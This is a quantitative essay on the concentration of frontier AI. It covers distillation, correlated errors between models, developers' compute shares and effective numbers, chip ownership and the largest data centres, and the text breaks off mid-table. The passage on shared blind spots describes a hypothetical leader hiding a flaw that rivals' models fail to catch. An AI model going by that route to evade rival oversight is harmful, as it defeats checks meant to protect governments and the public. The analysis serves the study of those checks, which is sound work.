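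OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic can see their own traffic, but they compete with the developers they accuse and benefit from restrictions on them. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation improved the models. scaling01 accepts that some Chinese progress comes from distillation, but considers the extent unknown.

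A follower's place in the count should depend on whether it would keep pace if the leaders stopped releasing models. If it would fall behind, it partly relies on the leaders' consent, even if it has its own money and chips. It could still use its current model to oppose an actor already trying to escape checks, but it would become a weaker rival with each new generation of models.

scaling01 estimates that Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 ECI points a year, almost exactly the frontier's pace. If Moonshot's rate fell to 7 points a year after all the leading developers withheld their models, while the frontier kept gaining 14, Moonshot would fall six months further behind every year. At that rate, a follower that started 4.4 months behind would pass the six-month threshold in about three months.

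Nobody has run this test. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected users on 7 April 2026, but 16 days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which is at about the same level on the ECI. As long as several leading developers sell their best models, none of them can cut off a follower's supply of outputs alone, but a government could do so by restricting all of them at once.

Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since August–October 2025, which is consistent with more distillation. scaling01 offers several other explanations. Following is easier than leading because the leaders have already shown what works, and the index tests skills that are easy to train towards. The comparison also covers only the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, which may have had a lucky period.

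Kimi K3's results also suggest that Moonshot has considerable ability of its own. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and it led in front-end coding. Copying alone would not usually put a model ahead of its sources. But distillation could still have given Moonshot a better starting point for its own training, so these results don't show that Moonshot would keep pace without distillation.

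Even if the test happened, its result would be hard to interpret from public data. Once the leaders stopped releasing models, published scores would show followers closing in on the leaders' old models, regardless of the leaders' private progress. scaling01 suspects this explains part of K3's apparent catch-up, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already holding back their most capable models.

### When rivals make the same mistakes

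Two developers' models can share weaknesses even if neither developer copied the other, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one set of questions, they did so 60 percent of the time. With four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

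Models agreed substantially more when they shared a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more with each other.

Suppose the leader hides a flaw in software that many governments use, and four rivals check the software with their own models. Each model has a 20 percent chance of missing the flaw. If the misses are independent, all four models will miss it about once in 600 cases. But if half of each model's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all four will miss it in about one case in ten. The leader could also look for blind spots in its own model and expect its rivals' models to share some of them.

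The evidence for shared blind spots is less direct than this example. Agreement on a wrong answer does not measure how often two models fail on the same question, although Kim and colleagues found similar results when they counted every question that either model got wrong. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so models could choose the same ones without sharing any training data. And a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how AI agents perform when they can run software, check their work and ask people for help.

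Shared errors matter most when rivals have to notice something or give advice, and less when they already know about the threat and need computing power to respond. They can also hurt the leader, since its own model may overlook the same flaws in its plans. A tight capability cutoff has a drawback for detection because it selects the most accurate models, whose errors tend to be the most similar. A somewhat weaker model with a different training history may catch something that the best models all miss.

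## Calculating each developer's share of compute and the effective number

A count of developers gives a company with 600,000 H100-equivalents the same weight as one with 1.7 million. Compute limits how many model copies and experiments a developer can run, so a rival with good models but few chips may be too weak to stop the leader. Weighted by compute, the five largest American developers at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 4.5 developers of equal size. If the ties between Google, Anthropic and SpaceX make them act as one, the number falls to 2.4.

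### How Epoch AI estimates compute use

No developer publishes a full list of the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group works backwards from electrical power, spending and known data centres. Each uncertain input gets a range instead of a single value. A program draws a value from every range, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The middle result is the median, and 90 percent of the results fall inside the stated interval. Epoch AI gives these figures for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

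| Developer | Main evidence | Median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and DeepMind's likely share of them | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 |
| Anthropic | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and the lab's likely share of them | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 |
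| SpaceXAI | Chips at known sites | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 |

OpenAI disclosed 0.6 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt can power about 690 of them. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's compute therefore more than quadrupled in 2025 while its power only tripled. A separate estimate, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, so the OpenAI figure is fairly solid.

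The estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have wanted its competitor to look small, and Epoch allows for a larger error. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the rest ran Nvidia and Google chips, at about 977. The average is 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.19 million in total.

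The power-based figure for Anthropic is more believable than the lower one implied by its spending. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. If its compute had been in the same proportion, it would have had only 0.73 million H100-equivalents, below the bottom of the interval. But two Amazon sites alone probably gave it 500,000 to 700,000, and it also rented many Nvidia and Google chips. Its spending may have been low relative to its compute because it added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips.

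The estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend much more on guesswork. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, and it says around half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch assumes DeepMind's models used about 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half, which averages to 46 percent of the fleet, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. DeepMind's share of the internal half could be from 40 to 80 percent. For Meta, Epoch assumes the AI lab used about half of the running chips and the systems that select posts and ads used most of the rest.

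SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has said what is in its two Colossus data centres. The documentation gives a median of 635,000, slightly higher than the table's, and includes a one-in-three chance that some of the second group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running. Using that figure would not noticeably change any of the results below.

Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch leaves out the compute Microsoft used to do this for OpenAI's models, which may have equaled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. It includes the compute used this way for Anthropic's models, roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it. When judging whether one actor could escape all checks, it would be better to exclude both, since a developer may be unable to move that compute to other work.

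### The leader's share and the effective number

The five medians add up to 6.127 million H100-equivalents. A developer's share is its own compute divided by that total, and the top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. In symbols, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) and the effective number are:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²  
effective number = 1 / HHI

| Developer | Share | Running total (top-k share) | Share squared |
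|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 28.4% | 0.0809 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 54.3% | 0.0668 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 73.7% | 0.0377 |
| Meta | 16.3% | 90.0% | 0.0264 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 100% | 0.0101 |

The squared shares add up to an HHI of 0.222, so the effective number is 4.5. It is close to five because the shares are fairly even. Squaring gives large developers extra weight, so OpenAI, with 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, contributes eight times as much to the HHI.

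The same calculation for the end of 2024 gives an effective number of about 4.6. The five developers' total compute quadrupled in 2025 but became hardly any more concentrated. Based on the median estimates, DeepMind had the largest share in 2024, at 29 percent, and OpenAI had 26 percent, though their intervals overlapped.

The effective number can hide a dominant leader. If one developer had 47 percent of the compute and 53 others had 1 percent each, the effective number would be 4.4, almost the same as for the five. But the leader would have nearly as much compute as all the others combined, and the 53 others would have to coordinate to oppose it. In fact, the other four developers together have 2.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, and DeepMind and any one of the other three could muster more than OpenAI has. The leader's share should therefore always be reported with the effective number.

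### How the intervals could change who leads

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is 160,000 H100-equivalents, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the chance that DeepMind had more compute is just under 40 percent. The next table uses the ends of the intervals for some developers and the medians for the others.

| Assumption | Leader | Leader's share | Effective number |
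|---|---|---|---|
| All medians | OpenAI | 28% | 4.5 |
| DeepMind high, OpenAI low | DeepMind | 39% | 4.0 |
| Anthropic high, OpenAI and DeepMind low | Anthropic | 31% | 4.5 |
| Meta high, OpenAI and DeepMind low | Meta | 29% | 4.6 |
| DeepMind high, everyone else low | DeepMind | 44% | 3.6 |

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and it doubts that Meta led, so the cases where either company leads are unlikely. The most even split that the intervals allow has an effective number of about 4.8.

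Which developer has the most compute is therefore much less certain than how concentrated the compute is. No combination of values inside the intervals gives any one developer more than half of the five developers' compute.

### Counting linked developers together

Counting two developers as one means adding their shares before squaring the total, which raises the HHI by twice the product of the shares. For Google and Anthropic, the increase is 2 × 0.258 × 0.194, or 0.100. The HHI rises to 0.322 and the effective number falls to 3.1.

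| Grouping | Largest group's share | HHI | Effective number | Others' compute relative to largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate developers | 28% | 0.222 | 4.5 | 2.5 times |
| Google and Anthropic as one | 45% | 0.322 | 3.1 | 1.2 times |
| Google, Anthropic and SpaceX as one | 55% | 0.413 | 2.4 | 0.8 times |
| By state | 100% | 1 | 1 | None |

If all three linked companies acted together, OpenAI and Meta would have to oppose them with less compute, even combined. This is a worst case, because the contracts and shareholdings that link the three do not give any of them control over the others.

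The effective number of states is exactly 1, since all five developers are American. But Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far, which the group says is mostly because of how far its research has got. If Chinese developers had a tenth as much compute as the five, in line with the tenfold American advantage Transformer reported, the effective number would be 1.1² / 1.01, or about 1.2. China therefore looks like a much weaker check when states are weighted by compute than it did in the September capability count, which found two states within six months of the frontier.

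Treating linked developers as either fully merged or fully separate is crude. Competition economists have a modified HHI for companies that own parts of each other. For every pair i and j, it adds the product of their shares multiplied by a weight λ:

modified HHI = HHI + Σ λᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here λᵢⱼ is how much i's managers care about a dollar of j's profit compared with a dollar of i's own profit. The sum includes each pair twice, once with λᵢⱼ and once with λⱼᵢ.

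Suppose developer A has 60 percent of the compute and developer B has 40 percent. The HHI is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and the effective number is 1.9. A then buys a right to 20 percent of B's profits but no votes, so A's weight on B's profit is 0.2. B owns nothing in A, so its weight on A's profit is zero. The adjustment adds 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.048 to the HHI, so the modified HHI is 0.568 and the effective number is 1.8. A full merger would set both weights to 1 and reduce the effective number to 1.

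If Google had a right to, say, 15 percent of Anthropic's profits, the five-developer effective number would fall only from 4.5 to 4.4. That drop is too small, because Anthropic's reliance on Google for chips and debt guarantees limits its freedom far more than the shareholding does. An analyst could instead set the weights by how far each company would hold back to protect the other. If Anthropic would never act against Google, its weight on Google is 1, and if Google's weight on Anthropic stays at 0.15, the effective number is 3.6. But no data set supplies such weights, so the unadjusted and fully merged figures should appear next to any adjusted one.

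The formula also breaks down when a small shareholder has full control. If A could direct B while receiving only 20 percent of its profits, a dollar of A's own profit would be worth five times as much to A as a dollar of B's. B's weight on A's profit would then be 5, and the effective number would fall to 0.6, less than one developer. It is better to merge the two shares whenever one developer can direct the other.

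### The world's compute as the denominator

OpenAI's share is 28 percent of the five developers' compute but far less of the world's. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so the number running was about 16 million if the average delay was one quarter and 12 million if it was two quarters.

| World total | OpenAI's share | Five developers' share |
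|---|---|---|
| 12 million running | 14.5% | 51% |
| 16 million running | 10.9% | 38% |
| 20 million sold | 8.7% | 31% |

The estimates of compute use count only running chips, so the fair comparison is with the first two rows, which match Epoch's own range of 10 to 15 percent for OpenAI. Smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations probably use most of the rest.

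Calculating a reliable effective number for the whole world requires knowing how that remainder is divided. With a total of 16 million, the effective number is about 31 if thousands of small users share the remainder and 2.4 if one actor has all of it.

The five-developer total is the better denominator for comparing organisations that can build a leading model, while the world total is more useful for measuring how much hardware the leader doesn't control. Anyone with enough of that hardware could run an open-weight model several months behind the frontier. But most of it is already being used for other work, and not all of its users can decide freely how to use it, because, according to Epoch AI, five hyperscalers own 71 percent of the world's AI compute.

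The parent companies could also change the ranking quickly. By Epoch's median estimates, Google was using about 740,000 H100-equivalents for internal work unrelated to DeepMind. If it moved all of them to DeepMind, the lab would have 2.3 million, a third more than OpenAI, without taking any from cloud customers. Search and advertising would suffer, but Google might accept that in an emergency. OpenAI rents its compute and has no similar reserve.

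### Partial figures for 2026

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* still listed the September edition of the compute estimates, so there is no newer comparison of all five developers. But changes at individual companies are large enough to make the December 2025 ranking doubtful.

Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100-equivalents when it rented Colossus 1, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana site grew by about 200,000 in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic gave up no compute elsewhere, it had at least 1.7 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. In April Anthropic said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, equal to about 660,000 H100s, and expected nearly a gigawatt of Trainium capacity by the end of 2026.

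SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents available in the middle of 2026, even after the rental to Anthropic. SpaceX then agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October, probably worth about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI was approaching 1.44 million chips. That number is not comparable with Epoch's because it counts chips, and a current Nvidia chip is worth about 2.5 H100s. The company was also still building the power plant it needed to bring all the chips online.

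Spending is a poor substitute for a new compute estimate because the price of compute varies. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), it spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter, including $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost much more than the same compute under a multi-year contract. If the short-term price was double the usual rate, the $9.9 billion bought as much compute as $7.4 billion would have at the usual rate. Compute would then have risen by only about 32 percent between the two quarters, while spending rose by 77 percent.

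Prices also differ between companies. Google's rental from SpaceX costs $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch estimates $1.20 to $1.50 for Meta's long contracts in 2025. An analyst who converted both companies' bills into compute at one price could be wrong by a factor of three.

As a rough projection, if OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute during 2026 and the other three developers triple theirs, OpenAI's share of the five developers' total would rise to 33 percent by the end of the year and the effective number would fall to 4.3. The other four could still respond at this modest level of concentration, but several more years of the same growth could leave them unable to.

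### Whether two developers could reach 80 percent of the world's compute

Epoch AI illustrates what several years of such growth would mean. OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, so their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

| Years from start | Share of all compute | Share of compute added that year |
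|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

After five years the exact result is 84 percent, which Epoch rounds to about 80. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept their present proportions, OpenAI would have half of the world's compute. The effective number for the whole world would then be at most 2.7, even if everyone else's compute was divided among a very large number of holders. All other developers and users together would have only about as much compute as OpenAI, and about a third as much if Anthropic is excluded.

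The trend cannot continue for long. As the last column shows, the two companies would need 95 percent of all new compute in the fifth year and 126 percent in the sixth. Their growth would have to slow to the world's rate, or world production would have to speed up. Competition for chips would probably slow them earlier, since continued growth at this rate would leave Google, Meta and every other buyer with a shrinking share of the supply.

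The result also depends on the starting share and the growth rates. Epoch estimates the actual starting share at 15 to 20 percent, and starting at 15 percent gives 63 percent after five years. If the two companies grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would rise from 20 to 43 percent.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own plans suggest slower growth after 2026. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Anthropic's building programme, puts the company's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. If compute per unit of power keeps improving by about a third a year, Anthropic's compute would grow 2.5-fold in 2027 and about twofold in 2028. OpenAI expects a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. With the same improvement, going from 5.5 gigawatts to 12 would multiply its compute by about 2.9. Both companies' growth in 2027 would be below the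 threefold world growth in Epoch's illustration, so their combined share could stop rising as early as that year.

However, companies have been revising these plans upwards. OpenAI raised its planned compute bill from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, reached $900.9 billion by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026.

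A shortage of money could eventually stop the trend. World investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Investment grew by about 70 percent to support the tripling of compute in 2025. Five more years at that rate would multiply investment by 14, to more than a tenth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks investment could grow this much only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. But its later study of Anthropic's financing, from August, concluded that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, so funding may run short too late to prevent a large rise in concentration.

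New competitors could also prove the projection wrong. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that economies of scale and scope may push the AI market towards concentration, and that power would then accumulate with whoever controls the most capable systems. But it also points to xAI, whose Grok-2 model put it among the top three developers within 17 months of its founding. A rich enough entrant could do the same as long as chips were for sale, but in the fifth year of Epoch's illustration, only 5 percent of new chips would be available to anyone else.

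### Efficiency, research compute and timing

A large share of compute doesn't guarantee a good model. Meta's AI lab had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it fell 22 months behind the frontier before it released Muse Spark. Of the six developers within six months of the frontier in September 2026, Epoch has compute estimates for four, and their effective number is 3.6. Adding the other two, Moonshot and Alibaba, would raise it by an unknown amount. Comparing the totals also requires assuming that every chip is equally busy, since Epoch does not estimate how much capacity is idle.

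How developers split compute between research and serving customers affects who can keep up. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training that year and $2.7 billion on running its models. If its compute divided the same way, Anthropic had about 720,000 H100-equivalents for research and training, or 82 percent of OpenAI's amount, although its total compute was 68 percent of OpenAI's. DeepMind may have had more than either, at about a million, but this is a weak estimate based on Google's research spending.

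Anthropic seems to have kept this priority in 2026. Most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A follower that spends its compute this way can stay closer to the leader than you would expect from its total compute.

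Developers could also move the compute that serves customers to research. OpenAI could roughly double its research compute by cutting off its users, though it would lose most of its revenue. This would help a rival in a short emergency, but also a leader that no longer needed customers.

A developer's share of compute affects how long it takes to respond. Suppose finding and fixing the weaknesses that a hostile leader is exploiting takes 100 million H100-equivalent hours. If each used all its December 2025 compute, OpenAI would need a little over two days and SpaceXAI almost seven. Either might be fast enough against a slow legal or commercial takeover, but a difference of more than four days could decide the outcome of an automated cyberattack.

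Shares can also change faster than anyone updates the estimates. If SpaceX had rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in December 2025 instead of May 2026, the effective number would have fallen from 4.5 to 4.3 without anyone installing a new chip.

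## Finding who owns the chips and the largest training sites

At the end of 2025 OpenAI used more compute than any other developer, by Epoch AI's median estimates, but owned almost none of it. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supplied most of its compute, and Amazon and Google supplied most of Anthropic's. A developer that uses more compute could respond more strongly to a harmful act today, but whoever owns that compute could interrupt the response.

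### What an owner can do

An owner can decline to renew a contract, end it early, or break it and pay damages later. It can also give the chips to the tenant's rivals, whether another customer or its own AI lab. Suppose, for illustration, that Google owned 300,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents. DeepMind had about 1.3 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If Google moved the 300,000 to DeepMind, the ratio would rise to 2.1.

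A contract may give the tenant some warning. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, at least one contract for SpaceX's Colossus data centres lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. That might give a tenant with other suppliers enough time to switch, but in a crisis an owner might ignore the notice period.

Several companies can control parts of the same site. At Abilene in Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate venture, Lancium owns the campus, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*. Crusoe built eight data-centre buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) reports that Oracle also owns the chips. A dispute with Lancium or Crusoe could close the site, but only Oracle could easily let someone else use the chips, so chip ownership is the most useful layer to count.

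### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the shares of Google and China. Meta's share below is its 2.3 million H100-equivalents divided by a world total of about 20 million.

| Owner | Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 |
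|---|---|
| Google | About 25% |
| Meta | About 11% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | About 35% |
| All Chinese companies | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else | About 24% |

If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had equal shares and there were very many smaller owners, the effective number of owners would be about nine. A similar calculation for users gave about 31, so control over chips is more concentrated than their use.

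Google would be the hardest developer to stop by withholding hardware. It owns its chips, and TPUs account for almost 4 million (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. The other four hyperscalers got most of their compute from Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic, which led on capability in September 2026, are much more exposed to a hardware cutoff.

Epoch AI builds these estimates from chipmakers' sales. Its *AI Chip Owners* explains how it converts revenue into numbers of chips and divides them among buyers, using company filings, analysts' research and press reports. Like the estimates of use, the ownership estimates come with intervals. Two owners' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain, because both depend on the same estimate of Nvidia's total sales.

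Joint ventures are one weakness of the method. Epoch assigns ownership without a strict legal test and may credit a technology company with chips that partly belong to outside investors. Such investors own part of the chips in some of xAI's data centres and will own part of those at Hyperion, a site Meta is building in Louisiana. Other chips are security for loans, so a lender may gain control of them if the borrower defaults.

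Epoch also has an "Other" category for buyers it cannot place among the large cloud companies, the leading developers or Chinese customers. The last row of the table includes this category, SpaceX and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Without SpaceX, that row comes to about a fifth of the world's compute. In the worst case, a single unknown owner could have nearly as much compute as Google, though a buyer that large would be hard to hide.

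The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Even if all of them were H100s, they would add only half a percentage point to China's share. Smuggling continued in 2025, but closing the gap with the American hyperscalers would take millions of chips. The share also leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the owners could withdraw.

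Finally, a chip counts as owned before it can be used. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Assembly and installation can then take months. This delay inflates the shares of the fastest-growing owners most, because more of their chips are still being assembled or installed.

### AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

A company could own millions of chips without having enough in one place to train a leading model in the usual way. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues therefore counted individual supercomputers in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They searched the web, company announcements and existing lists of supercomputers, then looked up each candidate's chips, starting date, owner and location by hand. They included systems that were on one campus and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading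 AI supercomputer at the time. They found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 older ones.

The data set covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. It is therefore better evidence of how fast the leading systems grew than of anyone's exact share of capacity. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, because the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year.

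Companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The performance of their leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the public sector. Over six years, that compounds to about 390-fold growth for companies and 47-fold for the public sector. The leading machine in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with more than 50 times Summit's performance. A government that wanted to counter a company's AI with its own would now mostly have to rent or take over private hardware.

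The United States had about 75 percent of the performance in the data set and China had 15 percent. China's share is three times its share of chip ownership at the end of 2025, but the two figures are nine months apart, and the supercomputer data are grouped by location instead of owner. Missing data probably explain some of the difference too, because Google seldom discloses where it uses its TPUs, which made up about a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues believe their distribution is broadly representative, but the ownership estimate is the better guide to the current balance.

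### The largest sites in late 2026

On 4 September 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest AI data centre, at an estimated 946 megawatts, according to a copy of Epoch AI's data that Globaia (2026) published. These figures measure IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, was just behind at 910 megawatts. It expanded to 1,037 megawatts in October and still led in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from early November. Colossus 2 leads again in Epoch AI's latest ranking, at 1,246 megawatts.

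Colossus 2 has about 8 percent of the power capacity at the 99 sites that Epoch tracks. Those sites have roughly 46 percent of the world's AI compute, though the interval is wide, from 30 to 79 percent. If power is a fair guide to compute, Colossus 2 has about 4 percent of the world total, and probably between 2 and 6 percent. Owning the top-ranked site would therefore give an actor only a small share of the world's compute.

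Epoch AI usually estimates a site's power by counting the cooling units on satellite images and working out how much heat they can remove. Company disclosures allow a more reliable method. SpaceX disclosed that the first part of Colossus 2 had 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, whose servers drew 210 megawatts. Adding 14 percent for other computing equipment gives 239 megawatts. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the first part had 278,000 H100-equivalents.

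These estimates can be far off. Epoch at first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it misidentified the type of cooling. It now expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by only a factor of 1.2, so their order is uncertain.

The site with the most compute also changes often. A June 2026 list by Epoch AI shows six changes between June 2025 and May 2026, with Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each in first place at some point. But by September Epoch had lowered its estimates for Meta's Prometheus site, and on the new figures Meta had never led. A short lead is therefore weak evidence about who could dominate, and the lead itself may be an error in the estimates.

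#### Ten sites and their owners

The next table ranks sites by compute, which matters more for training than power does. The top five come from Epoch's latest ranking and the rest from its records of individual sites. A dash means Epoch's records list no outside financier, though one may exist. The two Colossus sites may be among the xAI data centres that outside investors partly own.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | Known financiers | Country | H100-equivalents |
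|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection AI | Outside investors (possible) | United States | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle | United States | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | – | United States | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | – | United States | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | – | United States | 769,000 |
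| Pryor (North) | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative) | – | United States | 637,000 |
| Nusajaya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Malaysia | 584,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | – | United States | 446,000 |
| Lake Mariner | AI XPV Platform | Anthropic (likely) | Lenders, with partial support from Google | United States | 293,000 |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | Outside investors (possible) | United States | 276,000 |

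The lower half of the table is provisional because Epoch estimated the opening dates of the latest buildings at Pryor and Nusajaya without confirming them, and newer records may have changed the order. If the table ranked sites by power, the Mississippi site in Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026), with 284 megawatts, would replace Lake Mariner, with 210. A site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would also belong in the table if its first buildings opened in mid-November, as Epoch had estimated. Its developer had said only that the first phase should be complete in late 2026.

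The ten sites have seven known chip owners, or eight if Nusajaya's owner is not one of those seven. If Nusajaya's owner is counted separately and owners are weighted by compute, the effective number of owners is about 6.5. The table lists eight users, or seven if SpaceX has completed its purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. Only five of these users are among the nine developers that were within nine months of the frontier in September. The other four developers are Chinese, and none is known to use any of these sites, so counting rivals from the largest sites alone would miss them.

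OpenAI or Anthropic uses at least part of seven of the ten sites, and those seven have 72 percent of the compute in the table. Neither company owns the chips at any of them. OpenAI is an investor at Abilene, but Oracle owns the hardware. Anthropic's four sites have three chip owners, so Anthropic would keep some of its compute if it lost access to one owner's chips.

Ownership labels can be guesses. In June, Epoch AI projected that the Cedar Rapids site would become the world's largest in November 2027, but the owner of its chips was then unknown. Epoch's *AI data centers updates* reports that on 30 October the group named Meta as the speculative owner and user, and cut the site's planned compute from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For more than four months, then, a list of the largest planned sites would have shown no known chip owner for the top site.

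#### Horinger and the Chinese gap

The largest Chinese sites are much smaller than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has grown from 1.11 million to 1.48 million H100-equivalents, so the proportion is now 5.5 percent. Another building at Horinger, due in December, would bring it back to 7 percent.

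Horinger trails Colossus 2 by much less in power capacity than in compute. It has 170 megawatts of capacity and gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets nearly 1,200, because Horinger's Huawei Ascend chips use more electricity for the same work. If China built a site with these chips and as much power as Colossus 2, it would have only about 40 percent of the compute.

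Epoch's estimates for Chinese sites are especially uncertain because it often has to infer which chips a building holds. On 6 November it cut its estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, although its estimate of the site's power barely changed. But an error of that size would not put any known Huawei site near the top ten.

### Whether the largest site limits training

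A small site holds its users back more when they want to train a larger model. Suppose a training run achieves 40 percent of the chips' peak 8-bit speed. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took just under 10²⁵ operations and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. The last row is a hypothetical run ten times the size of Grok 4's.

| Training run | Time at Colossus 2 | Time at Horinger |
|---|---|---|
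| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 hours | Under 2 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 days | 3 months |
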